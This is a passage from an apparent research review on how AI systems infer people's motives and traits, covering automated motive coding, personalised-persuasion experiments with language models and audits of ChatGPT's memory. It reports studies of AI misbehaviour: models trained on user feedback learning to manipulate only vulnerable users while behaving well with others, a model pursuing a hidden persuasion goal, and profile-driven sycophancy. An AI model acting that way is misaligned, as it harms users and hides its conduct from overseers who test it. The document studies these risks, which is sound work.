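These figures are for each person's total score. Agreement on single sentences was lower, at .65 to .74, because some errors cancel out when the program adds up a person's sentences. Agreement also depended on the picture. For achievement in stories about a couple by a river, an earlier version of the model reached only .19, perhaps because few people write about achievement in response to that picture. Some of the disagreement came from human error. When three new coders looked at sentences on which the model and the original coders strongly disagreed, they agreed with the model 85% of the time.

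Pang, Ring and Huang (2026) trained another model on more than 350,000 sentences, according to Ring's *Motivational Computing* (2026). Brede and colleagues report in *Automatically Coding Implicit Motives in Picture Story Exercises* that a third model, their own, is about as accurate as expert coders and works in several languages. In *Comparing automated Implicit Motive models*, Ring (2026) ran all three on 1,358 sentences from the manual that researchers use to train human coders. The first three columns give the correlations with the experts' codes.

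| Model | Achievement | Affiliation | Power | Experts' codes it found | Its own codes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | .86 | .77 | .78 | 79% | 15% |
| Nilsson and colleagues | .60 | .71 | .65 | 76% | 34% |
| Brede and colleagues | .59 | .64 | .61 | 64% | 32% |

Human coders must reach an agreement of more than .85 on these sentences before they count as trained. Only one of the nine correlations in the table is that high. Ring helped build the model that did best. All three models would do better on a person's total score than they did on single sentences.

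In one sentence from the manual, two people laugh as they remember the day one of them pushed the other through the ice while skating. The experts coded it for both power and affiliation. Pang and colleagues' model also coded it for both, Brede and colleagues' model for power only, and Nilsson and colleagues' model for neither. Ring reports that even the best of the three has trouble with idioms, metaphors and implicit meanings, and advises researchers to keep checking its scores by hand.

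### What agreement with human coders validates

High agreement shows that a program applies the coding manual much as trained people do, but not that the manual measures motives. A program that agreed perfectly with human coders would produce the same scores, with the same correlation of about .37 between one year's scores and the next.

Tests that do not use human codes as the criterion provide better evidence. Nilsson and colleagues ran their models on stories from two classic experiments in which researchers had aroused people's motives, and the scores rose as they had in the original studies. Pang and colleagues report that their model's scores relate to other measures and outcomes as the theory predicts. Pimentel and Meyer (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Coders in Psychological Assessment*, recommend such checks for any automated coder. They used a language model to identify images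 of damage or sadness in people's descriptions of inkblots. Its totals correlated with patients' scores for depression, anxiety and similar problems at .59 to .71, about as strongly as human coders' totals did (.54 to .65). Because Pimentel and Meyer chose 84 patients in whom this relationship was already known to be strong, the test shows that the model can replace the coders, but not that inkblots reveal depression in general.

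A program can also predict behaviour well without agreeing closely with human coders. *Scoring Motivational Assessments with Free Responses via Transformers* (Demir, 2025) compared several language models that scored students' written answers about their motivation. One model, DeBERTa, predicted academic outcomes better than human raters did, even though it agreed with them only modestly. Its scores may reflect signs of motivation that the raters missed, or something else that predicts grades, such as writing ability. Demir also found that the models did not consistently measure the intended kinds of motivation and performed differently for different groups of students, which makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

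Results for picture stories may not carry over to chats with an assistant. Everyone who takes the Picture Story Exercise sees the same pictures, so differences in their stories must come from the writers. Chats have no common starting point. Someone who asks for help with a job application will write about success and ambition because the task requires it, and a program could mistake this for a strong achievement motive. Researchers have applied the coding rules to speeches and diaries, but Ring warns that using the programs on kinds of text missing from their training data requires particular care.

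### Testing the motive behind a particular act

Even an accurate measure of someone's general motives would not establish why they did one particular thing. A man with a strong power motive may still visit his mother in hospital because he is worried about her. The coding rules count unrequested help as a sign of the power motive, so helpful acts need to be interpreted with caution.

To find out why someone did something, researchers can look for a situation in which the possible motives would lead to different behaviour. For example, if the boss of the two people in the first section who stay late at the office takes a two-week holiday, the one who wants to impress the boss has less reason to stay, while the one who is avoiding home has as much reason as before.

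The result will seldom be conclusive, but probability theory shows how far it should change our minds. Suppose a man volunteers at a food bank every Saturday and often mentions it in his chats. The assistant infers that he does it for status, while he says he believes in the cause. Both explanations predict that he will volunteer, so the fact that he does so favours neither, and we might start with even odds. The food bank then stops publishing its volunteers' names and asks them not to post about their work. We estimate that he would continue with a probability of .3 if he wanted status and .8 if he cared about the cause. The rule for updating the odds is

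new odds of status = old odds × (probability of what he did if status) / (probability of what he did if cause)

If he continues, the odds become 1 × .3/.8 = .375, a probability of .375/1.375, or about .27. A second independent instance multiplies the odds by .375 again and lowers the probability to about .12.

| What happens | Probability that he volunteers for status |
|---|---|
| Before the change | .50 |
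| He continues anonymously | .27 |
| He also continues in a second independent instance | .12 |
| He stops at the first change | .78 |

The result depends on the estimated probability of continuing under each motive. A man who wants status might continue anonymously out of habit, or because his friends already know about it. If we raise his probability of continuing from .3 to .6, the first time he continues lowers the probability that he wants status only to .43, and the second time lowers it to .36. The test is informative only if the motives would lead to clearly different behaviour. Researchers should write down their estimates before the change, because afterwards it is easy to decide that a status seeker would have done whatever the man did.

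The second instance has to be independent of the first. Another Saturday at the same food bank would hardly count, since whatever brought him there last week, such as a lift from a neighbour, would probably bring him back this week. It would be better to check whether he also gives money anonymously, or turns down a seat on the annual gala committee to spend more time packing boxes.

He may instead come mainly for the company. Suppose all three motives start out equally likely, and that he would continue with a probability of .8 if he came for the company, the same as for the cause. His continuing then lowers the probability of status from .33 to .16, but leaves the cause and company equally likely at .42 each. To separate those two, we would need a different change, such as a shift on which he works alone. He may also have several motives at once, in which case it is more useful to ask how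 much his behaviour changes when the recognition disappears.

The test works best if the man doesn't know about it, because if he wants to look selfless, he has a reason to continue when he knows someone is checking. But it would be wrong for an assistant to secretly test its users, so it would have to rely on changes that happen anyway, such as a new policy at the food bank.

### Language models and people's reasons for acting

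Research on language models has progressed much further on scoring general motives than on explaining particular acts, and even the scoring research is limited. Demir's 2025 review found only nine studies that used models of this kind to score motivation. The story-coding programs and Demir's own models estimate how strongly a person is motivated in general. The researchers who tested them never asked a model why a real person had done a particular thing and then checked its answer against what the person did when conditions changed. LongNAP comes closer because it writes notes about what phone users may be trying to do, but its developers did not test whether the notes were accurate.

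A suitable test would start with people about to face a change, such as volunteers at a charity that will soon stop naming them. The model would read each person's chats from before the change and estimate how likely each motive is. The researchers would decide in advance what each motive predicts, then see who continues. They would also need to compare the model with a simple rule that everyone who has volunteered for years will carry on. If the model predicted no better than that rule, its claims about who volunteers for status would have added nothing to the prediction.

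## Experiments on whether accurate profiles make persuasion stronger

Suppose the assistant in the opening example is right that its user wants status. A company that advertises through the assistant could present an expensive laptop as the one senior managers carry. The danger depends on three claims: that AI can infer the motive, that messages fitted to it persuade better than others, and that persuading people this way is manipulation. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an AI could accurately infer traits that don't affect how people respond to messages, and a well-fitted message could persuade people simply because it is more useful to them.

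### What counts as manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens someone's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about its aim, and leaves people free to reject the case. Deception, which deliberately causes false beliefs, is a form of manipulation. Coercion, which takes options away, and nudging, which changes how options are arranged, are not.

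By this definition, an accurate profile can serve either kind of persuasion. If the profile shows that the user travels a lot, the assistant can point out that the laptop is light, which gives the user a reason to buy it. If the profile shows that the user worries about status, the assistant can hint that colleagues have noticed the old laptop, so that the user buys the new one without thinking about the price.

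Akbulut and colleagues also separate process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always causes process harm, because it disregards a person's right to decide for themselves. It causes outcome harm only if it works and the new belief or choice is bad for the person. Their experiments on public policy, finance and health involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro pursued a hidden goal in conversation, and how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. An experiment that measures only changes of opinion therefore can't show that manipulation took place. Most experiments on personalised persuasion measure only opinions, choices or ratings of the message.

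Some researchers think secrecy is enough to make persuasion manipulative. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* describes political messages as arguably manipulative when they are matched to people's personalities without their awareness or control. Secrecy conflicts with being open about one's aims, but a persuader who admits to using a profile can still exploit a person's weakness.

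### Advertisements matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. In the first two, the researchers inferred each person's personality from a single Like, such as "Stargate" for introversion or "Making People Laugh" for extraversion.

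In the first campaign, women saw a beauty retailer's advertisement designed for either extraverts or introverts. Women whose advertisement matched their inferred personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something. About 15 in every 100,000 women bought something after a matching advertisement, and about 10 after a mismatched one. In the second campaign, people were 1.31 times as likely to install a crossword app if the advertisement matched their level of openness. The third campaign promoted a puzzle game to an audience that was introverted on average. An advertisement written for introverts brought 15% more installs than the company's usual one, though it may just have been a better advertisement.

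Dean Eckles and colleagues objected in 2018 that Facebook had not assigned people to advertisements at random. Its software shows each advertisement to the people it expects to respond, so those who saw the matching version may have differed from those who saw the other. This may have happened in the crossword campaign, where the matching advertisement reached 18,210 people low in openness and the mismatched one reached only 8,926. This was also the only audience in which matching significantly increased installs.

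Language models have since made it easy to write a separate version of a message for each person. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT and its predecessor write messages for people with particular traits or values. They tested the messages on 1,788 people, whose traits they measured with questionnaires. Of the 33 effects they measured, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Matching messages to traits worked most consistently for openness and extraversion, and never worked for agreeableness.

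The last of these studies is the most informative because it compared personalised messages with general ones. ChatGPT wrote each of 297 participants an advertisement for a weekend in Rome, tailored to the trait on which they were furthest from average. Participants rated it 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale than a general advertisement and said they would pay $58 more for the trip. A similar test using advertisements for trainers found no significant advantage. Nobody bought anything in either test, so the results show only what people said they would do.

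Ratings of a message are an even weaker measure than stated intentions. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), four British samples of 440 to 804 people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the advertisements matched their personality. The paper cites a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated at .41 with attitudes or intentions, which means they account for only about 17% of the variation in those outcomes.

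### Political messages and debates

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, measured people's opinions directly. They randomly assigned 8,587 Americans to see no message or read one of about 200 words in which GPT-4 argued for one side of a political issue. GPT-4 wrote some messages for a general audience, tailored some to facts the reader had reported, such as age, religion and party, and tailored others to false facts about the reader.

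| Message | Average effect on opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Written for people in general | 6.20 |
| Fitted to the reader's own attributes | 4.83 |
| Fitted to the wrong attributes | 3.12 |

Fitting the messages to the reader made no significant difference compared with the general messages, and neither did using nine attributes instead of one. The general messages did significantly better than those fitted to the wrong attributes. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports a similar result for donation appeals. Falsely personalised appeals consistently did worst, while correctly personalised ones raised more than general appeals in one study but not in another.

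A poor fit can therefore put people off even if a good fit helps little. The first two Facebook campaigns compared matching advertisements only with mismatched ones, so the company might have sold as much with one good advertisement for everyone.

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz responded that simple demographic facts are a poor basis for personalisation and that richer psychological information would work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) pointed out that age, race and party strongly influence political attitudes, and that campaigns have access to these facts but not to voters' psychological traits. They agreed that other methods might show an advantage for personalisation. Profiles inferred from chats could give campaigns the psychological information they lack, but only if the profiles are accurate and campaigns can obtain them.

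Conversation gives a persuader more chances to use personal information than a single message does. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a topic online for about ten minutes with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked it. When GPT-4 did not have the information, the odds were 22% higher, which was not a statistically significant difference.

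Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information shows the effect of personalisation. Dividing the two odds gives 1.81/1.22, or about 1.49. If we paired one debate of each kind, GPT-4 with the information would be more persuasive in about 60% of the pairs where the two differed. This result was only just significant (p = .04) and is based on 150 debates of each kind.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found a much smaller advantage from personalisation. Its experiments involved 76,977 British adults and 19 language models, which argued for positions on 707 political issues. The team tried three ways of using personal information, including the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the average change in opinion, with a margin of error from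 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so misleading claims may be a bigger concern than the use of personal information.

Other political studies also offer little support for a large effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a general one. In three experiments in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), personalisation appeared to be the most effective strategy, but the advantage disappeared in a fourth that added a control group whose answers were not personalised.

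### Financial and personal advice

Political opinions may be unusually hard to influence with personal information, because many people have already heard the arguments that suit them. Someone choosing an investment may be more open to an argument about their own circumstances. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers assigned in advance. For some participants, it fitted its arguments to their demographics and values, and for some, it matched its style to their personality.

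When the AI fitted its arguments to the participant, 59% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35% when it did not, and the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking doubled. Matching the style to personality had no reliable effect. The AI's persuasion therefore benefited mainly from information about people's circumstances and values, which are easier to ask about than to infer from how someone writes.

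Participants noticed that the arguments were personal and felt more influenced by them, but they didn't rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. User satisfaction scores would therefore not have shown the effect. The experiment also shows why it is hard to decide what counts as manipulation. The AI used real market data and appealed to what mattered to the participant, as rational persuasion should, but it would have argued for its assigned ranking even if that ranking didn't suit the participant.

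In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a model about relationships every day for five days. For one group, the model had a summary of a questionnaire each person had completed. For another, it had summaries of their earlier conversations, and for a third, it had no information about them. Participants' views of the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness to them changed mainly with repeated use, not with personalisation, though personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. The study is closer to ordinary use than a single debate, but it didn't test whether a model with a hidden aim could use the summaries to change people's minds.

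### Which experiments used inferred traits

To test whether AI profiles help a persuader, an experiment must have the persuader use information that a computer has inferred. Most experiments instead use what participants say about themselves.

| Experiment | Information about the person | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues: Facebook campaigns | Extraversion or openness | Inferred from Likes |
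| Matz and colleagues: generated messages | Personality, values or political ideology | Self-report |
| Hackenburg and Margetts: political messages | Up to nine demographic and political facts | Self-report |
| Salvi and colleagues: debates | Six demographic and political facts | Self-report |
| Hackenburg and colleagues: political conversations | Opinions, reasons and demographics | Self-report |
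| Rahman and colleagues: stock advice | Personality, demographics and values | Self-report |
| Akbulut and colleagues: relationship advice | Summary of a questionnaire or of earlier chats | Self-report or conversation history |

People can usually report their age and education correctly, so the experiments with demographics show what a persuader can do with nearly accurate data, while those with personality questionnaires show the effect of using a person's self-image. Only the Facebook campaigns used inferred traits to sell something, and they didn't assign advertisements at random. The conversation summaries come closest to what an assistant learns from its users, but they record what people said and don't necessarily include judgements about their personality.

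None of these experiments varied the accuracy of a psychological profile to test whether more accurate profiles make persuasion stronger. To test this, researchers could randomly give the same model the AI's profile of the user, a stranger's profile, a profile based on ratings by the user's friends, or no profile.

### How much accuracy adds

Without such an experiment, a simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much accuracy might strengthen persuasion. Suppose a company has one advertisement for extraverts and another for introverts, and both work equally well on average. Each additional standard deviation of extraversion strengthens a person's response to the first advertisement by b and weakens their response to the second by b. The company sends the first to everyone whose profile rates them above average in extraversion, and the second to everyone else.

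In a normal distribution, people are on average about 0.8 standard deviations from the mean. If the profile had perfect validity, the people who received the first advertisement would therefore be 0.8 standard deviations more extraverted than average. If its validity is r, they are only 0.8 × r more extraverted, because some of them are in the wrong group. The same holds in reverse for the second advertisement. Compared with sending everyone the same advertisement,

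average gain ≈ 0.8 × b × r

The table shows the result for b = 0.10. The last column assumes that half the people would buy the product if everyone saw the same advertisement.

| Validity of the profile (r) | Gain in standard deviations | Share who buy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| .3 | .024 | 51.0% |
| .6 | .048 | 51.9% |
| 1 | .080 | 53.2% |

Doubling a profile's accuracy doubles the gain, but the gain stays small because b is small. Even if the profile is perfect, people won't respond much to a difference between advertisements that hardly matters to them. A company might gain more by writing a better advertisement for everyone.

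The gain over sending everyone the wrong advertisement is about 1.6 × b × r, twice the gain over sending everyone the same one. That second gain falls by half, to about 0.4 × b × r, if extraversion affects the response to only one of the two advertisements. It is smaller still if one advertisement works better for nearly everybody.

The formula also suggests how results based on questionnaires might carry over to AI profiles. Suppose the questionnaire behind the Rome advertisements had a validity of .8 and an AI profile based on someone's chats has a validity of .3. The 0.24-point advantage would then shrink to about 0.09 points. Agreement between AI profiles and self-report varies widely with the text, so the loss could be larger or smaller.

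In this calculation, validity means how closely the profile matches whatever determines the person's response, which may be their self-image. For example, someone who wrongly believes they are orderly may like an advertisement for a planner that calls its buyers organised. A profile that repeated their mistaken answers would then be more useful to the seller than an accurate one.

### Scale, repetition and vulnerable people

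Small effects can matter when a message reaches many people. In the example with b = 0.10, raising the profile's validity from .3 to .6 would add about 9,500 sales per million people. In the first Facebook campaign, the difference was about five purchases per 100,000 people, which would be about 530 purchases among ten million. Those purchases may not cover the cost of a company's advertisements, but fewer votes than that can decide a close election.

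Repetition could make a small effect larger, but the effects of separate messages don't necessarily add up. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion from a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Later messages may also repeat arguments that people have already considered. The 2026 field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* is evidence against a steady build-up of political influence, but it doesn't rule one out for shopping or personal decisions.

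An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. The average effect of 0.43 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could mean that personalisation moved everyone by 0.43 points, or that it moved 2% of people by 21.5 points and the rest not at all. A large sample makes the average more precise but doesn't show which happened. Some results suggest that people differ in how easily they are persuaded. Hackenburg and Margetts found that personalised messages persuaded people aged 46 or over significantly more than younger people. In the stock experiment, an exploratory result was that people with less investment expertise seemed more susceptible to the AI's advice.

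The average gain understates how much accuracy matters to someone looking for vulnerable people. Suppose an online casino wants to reach the 2% of people most prone to compulsive gambling and can afford to advertise to 10% of the population. If it chose people at random, it would reach 10% of the vulnerable group. If it chose those with the highest profile scores, it would reach about 28% of the group with a profile of validity .3, and about 58% with a validity of .6. Most people who saw the advertisements would not be vulnerable, but advertising to them would cost the casino little.

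### Exploiting what people don't know about themselves

An accurate profile might be most useful to a manipulator when it contradicts self-report by revealing something the user's friends can see but the user can't. People can resist persuasion once they recognise the tactic. If the user in the opening example knew they cared about status, they might be suspicious of the remark about senior managers. Because they deny caring about it, they have no reason to be on their guard, and they may believe they want the laptop for its screen.

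The argument assumes that awareness protects people, but the evidence for that is weak. In one of Matz and colleagues' studies of generated messages, telling participants that AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities made no detectable difference. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports that warnings did not remove the advantage of political advertisements matched to people's openness. The participants in the stock experiment felt the AI's influence and still moved towards its ranking. If knowing about a tactic barely makes people harder to influence, not knowing about it can't add much to the danger. However, these participants knew only that someone was targeting them, which is different from knowing that they have a specific weakness, such as a weakness for status.

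A message aimed at a blind spot may also fail because it doesn't match how people see themselves. Someone who sincerely thinks status is silly may find the remark about senior managers irrelevant or irritating. Readers may have reacted the same way to the messages that GPT-4 fitted to the wrong attributes. People can also recognise flattery even if they don't know how much they like it.

Experiments with self-reported traits can't settle whether accurate profiles make persuasion stronger, because people can't report a trait they don't know they have. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest test, in which 24 people wore virtual-reality headsets while a chatbot argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupil size. When participants didn't know this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points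 more persuasive on a seven-point scale with the measurements than without. Across these conversations and later ones in which participants did know, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without.

The measurements may not have caused these large differences. When the chatbot had the measurements, it also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, which it didn't have otherwise. It also asked fewer questions when it had the measurements, so it may have seemed more confident. Wei and colleagues did not test whether it judged anyone's emotions correctly. Giving the chatbot another person's measurements, with the same instructions, would show whether accurate information mattered. Even then, the result might not apply to blind spots, which are lasting mistakes about oneself, because a measurement such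 as a racing heart reflects a passing state.

A direct test would compare two groups whose friends rate them as equally interested in status, one that admits it and one that denies it. Within each group, researchers would randomly assign people to see either an appeal to status or a general message. If blind spots make people especially vulnerable to persuasion, the appeal to status should have a larger advantage over the general message in the group that denies the motive, and fewer people in that group should notice the attempt to appeal to their interest in status.

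### Systems that learn from people's reactions

An AI system can exploit people's weaknesses without an explicit profile. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. To do this, the models needed only something in the conversation that predicted which users would reward manipulation.

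A developer who tested such a model on a few dozen ordinary users would probably find nothing wrong. But real people may give less obvious signs of vulnerability than simulated ones, so the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour but not how often it happens.

Hackenburg and colleagues used real people's reactions in 56,283 political conversations to train a separate reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This added 2.32 percentage points to the persuasiveness of open-source models, more than five times the average gain from personalisation. It added only 0.63 points for models that companies had already trained extensively.

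The reward model used the conversation so far, so it could favour replies that suited a particular person without recording their traits. It also led the open-source models to make more factual claims, which tended to persuade people in general, so its success may not have come from tailoring replies to individuals. The result shows that training on reactions can increase persuasion more than personal data does, but it doesn't show that the system found individual weaknesses.

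What such training rewards partly determines whether it leads to manipulation. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) measures the change in a person's belief separately from how the model achieved it. It classifies 31 persuasion strategies as acceptable and another 11 as misaligned, mostly because those 11 distort the truth or coerce. Rewarding a model only for changing beliefs gives it no incentive to avoid the misaligned strategies, and deleting a user's stored profile would not change that.

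### Teaching, care and warnings

The same knowledge can help people. A tutor who knows that a student gives up easily can set shorter exercises, and a doctor who knows that a patient is disorganised can suggest a pill box. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence from 57 studies that printed health materials changed behaviour more when they reflected the reader's circumstances and attitudes. In their paper on the Facebook campaigns, Matz and colleagues suggest directing people with early signs of depression to professional advice. They also warn that a casino could use the same method to find people prone to gambling.

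A profile could also help people notice persuasion. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* proposes a tool that warns users when a text seems designed for their personality. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* reports an experiment that gave people truthful feedback on how extraverted they were, to help them recognise advertisements aimed at them. The feedback came from their own answers to eight questions, so it could not reveal a blind spot. An accurate AI profile might reveal one, but the user would have to believe it.

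A profile meant to help the user can still do harm. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that giving language models a user's profile made them agree with the user more often when they shouldn't. On factual questions, the rate rose from about 17% to 22%. Another person's profile had no significant effect overall, so the increase seems to depend on the profile fitting the user. An assistant given the profile of a user who takes pride in being organised might therefore agree that they have plenty of time before the tax deadline, when a reminder would be more useful.

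## Profiles kept by deployed assistants and the rules on their use

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have a memory feature that stores information from a user's chats and uses it in later ones. Most of the evidence about what these memories contain comes from an audit of ChatGPT, which found many entries about what users want, feel and plan. Most of these entries followed from something the user had written, but the audit did not test whether they were true of the user.

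### What ChatGPT stored about its users

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the chat records of 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States. The users requested their data from OpenAI under European data protection law and donated it to the researchers. The records showed each time ChatGPT saved something to its memory, so the team could trace every entry to the message that prompted it. They found 2,050 entries across 65 of the users.

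The team estimated how many entries users had requested by searching the messages that prompted them for terms such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory". Only 84 messages (4%) contained one, so the team concluded that ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without a request. The search could have missed requests, because all the terms listed in the paper are English and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. But even if it missed two requests for every one it found, ChatGPT would still have created almost nine in ten entries unasked.

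The team then had GPT-4o label each entry for psychological content, meaning any mention of the user's emotions, desires, intentions, perceptions, knowledge, beliefs or understanding of non-literal language. GPT-4o found at least one of these in 52% of entries. Two of the researchers labelled a sample, and GPT-4o agreed with them 93% of the time on average. Some categories are rare, which makes high agreement easier to reach. Only about 4% of entries mentioned a perception, so a program that always answered "no" for that category would have matched GPT-4o's labels about 96% of the time.

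The 52% also covers much more than personality. Almost three quarters of these entries recorded a desire, which could be an ambition or just a preference. One entry described the user as afraid of failure, especially in major career decisions, which is close to a claim about a trait. But the team's definition of psychological would also include a taste in music. ChatGPT mostly stored what people said they wanted and planned, so its entries about motives are closer to the explicit motives that questionnaires measure than to the implicit ones that picture stories are meant to reveal.

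GPT-4o labeled the ChatGPT memories of 35% of participants as containing health information, although OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT would not store such details unless the user asked. These labels are less reliable than the psychological ones, because when GPT-4o applied legal definitions of personal data, its labels matched the researchers' only 74% of the time.

### Grounded entries and accurate entries

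Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had said. They calculated this figure as the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's history. The share was 47% for the message that prompted the entry alone, and 63% with the user's earlier messages in the same conversation included. The 84% also counts words from earlier memory entries, which ChatGPT wrote, so one mistaken entry could make a later one look well supported.

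Matching words can also miss a difference in meaning. If a user writes that their brother is careless with money, the entry "The user is careless with money" repeats most of the words but describes the wrong person.

In a second test, which took meaning into account, GPT-4o compared each entry with the user's history and rated how well the history supported it. It rated 77% of entries as statements or paraphrases of what the user had said, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The researchers rated 50 entries themselves and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from files the user had uploaded, which GPT-4o was not given.

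Both tests measure whether an entry follows from the conversation (groundedness), which is different from whether it is true of the person (accuracy). The Nirvana example below comes from the audit, and the others are invented.

| What the user wrote | Memory entry | Grounded? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm a very organised person" | The user is organised | Yes | Not if they keep missing deadlines |
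| "Give me bands like Nirvana" | The user likes Nirvana | Weakly | Probably |
| A request to improve a friend's application for a nursing job | The user is a nurse | Weakly | No |

Checking groundedness is a good way to catch invented entries, but, like comparison with self-report, it rewards an assistant for repeating people's mistakes about themselves. The assistant could avoid this problem by recording who made each claim. For example, the entry "The user describes themselves as organised" is grounded, and it is accurate even if the user is not organised.

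### Changes since the audit

The audit examined a list of separate entries. OpenAI has since moved towards a summary that ChatGPT rewrites in the background as it processes more chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the change, which began with paying users in the United States in June 2026. OpenAI says it made the change partly because the old entries went out of date and ChatGPT tended to save things only after a strong cue. The audit's percentages may not apply to the new system. A summary of many chats leaves more room for general conclusions about a person, and its sentences are harder to trace to a single message.

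OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT's memory recalls facts, follows preferences and stays current, for example by no longer recommending restaurants in Singapore once the user's trip there is over. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that from 2025 to 2026 the score for factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and the score for staying current from 52.2% to 75.1%. None of the three tests covers whether ChatGPT is right about what someone is like.

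### What users think of inferences about them

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable*, showed 18 American ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their chat histories. A research tool made the inferences, so the study shows how people react to such claims but not which ones OpenAI keeps. Participants rated 215 inferences, about 12 each. Participants picked half of these because the inferences stood out to them, and the tool selected the other half because it scored them as sensitive.

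Participants were more curious than upset, and their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. One participant did not dispute the tool's inference that she might be socially isolated, but it startled her because she had not expected anyone to work it out from her chats.

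Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. These ratings are another form of self-report, with the weaknesses described earlier.

The mistakes they described, however, were ones users are well placed to spot. One participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. It also treated a single request as a habit and inferred an interest in acting from a brainstorming session for a course. Users can recognise these errors without deep self-knowledge because they remember why the text was there.

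Participants could also be uncomfortable with an inference because it was accurate. They rated 22 inferences as inaccurate and uncomfortable, and 15 as accurate and uncomfortable. Those 15 included sensitive emotional topics and unpublished research plans. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no reason for it to remember anything about family or feelings.

Participants therefore wanted to correct false inferences, restrict who could use true ones, and have some expire when a task ended. Their comfort averaged 3.75 when the AI company used an inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so it is unclear which affected comfort more. The sample was also small and unusually familiar with AI.

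### What one conversation about mental health can reveal

An assistant that stores nothing about a user can still infer a lot from a single chat. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users to avoid exposing real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructed to treat personal information as private, played 240 people whose details came from a US health survey. GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing those details, then read each finished conversation and guessed up to three values for each of 21 attributes, such as age, occupation and history of counselling.

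On average, GPT-5.4's first guess was right for 33% of the 21 attributes, and one of its three guesses was right for 41%. It found enough evidence to guess at about nine attributes per conversation, and 76.5% of its first guesses at those were right. The figures for three guesses overstate its accuracy on some attributes. Psychological distress, for instance, had only three possible levels, so three different guesses had to include the right one. The first guess at distress was right 65% of the time, compared with 33% for always naming the same level.

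All but one of the simulated conversations revealed at least one of six sensitive facts about mental health, and 45% revealed all six. Wang and colleagues think this probably overstates the risk to real users. GPT-5.4 found evidence of how depressed the person was in 86% of the simulated conversations, but in only 27% of real counselling transcripts. It found evidence of the person's sex in 25% of the simulated conversations and 86% of the real transcripts.

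The simulation's advantage over studies of real people is that the researchers know the right answers, because they wrote each character's profile in advance. But such a character cannot be mistaken about itself. The study therefore shows how well a model recovers facts the speaker knows, which is easier than judging traits that people often misjudge in themselves.

The results also suggest that deletion has limits. If a user deletes an entry about depression but keeps the chats it was based on, a model that rereads those chats may draw the same conclusion.

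### Who should have the last word

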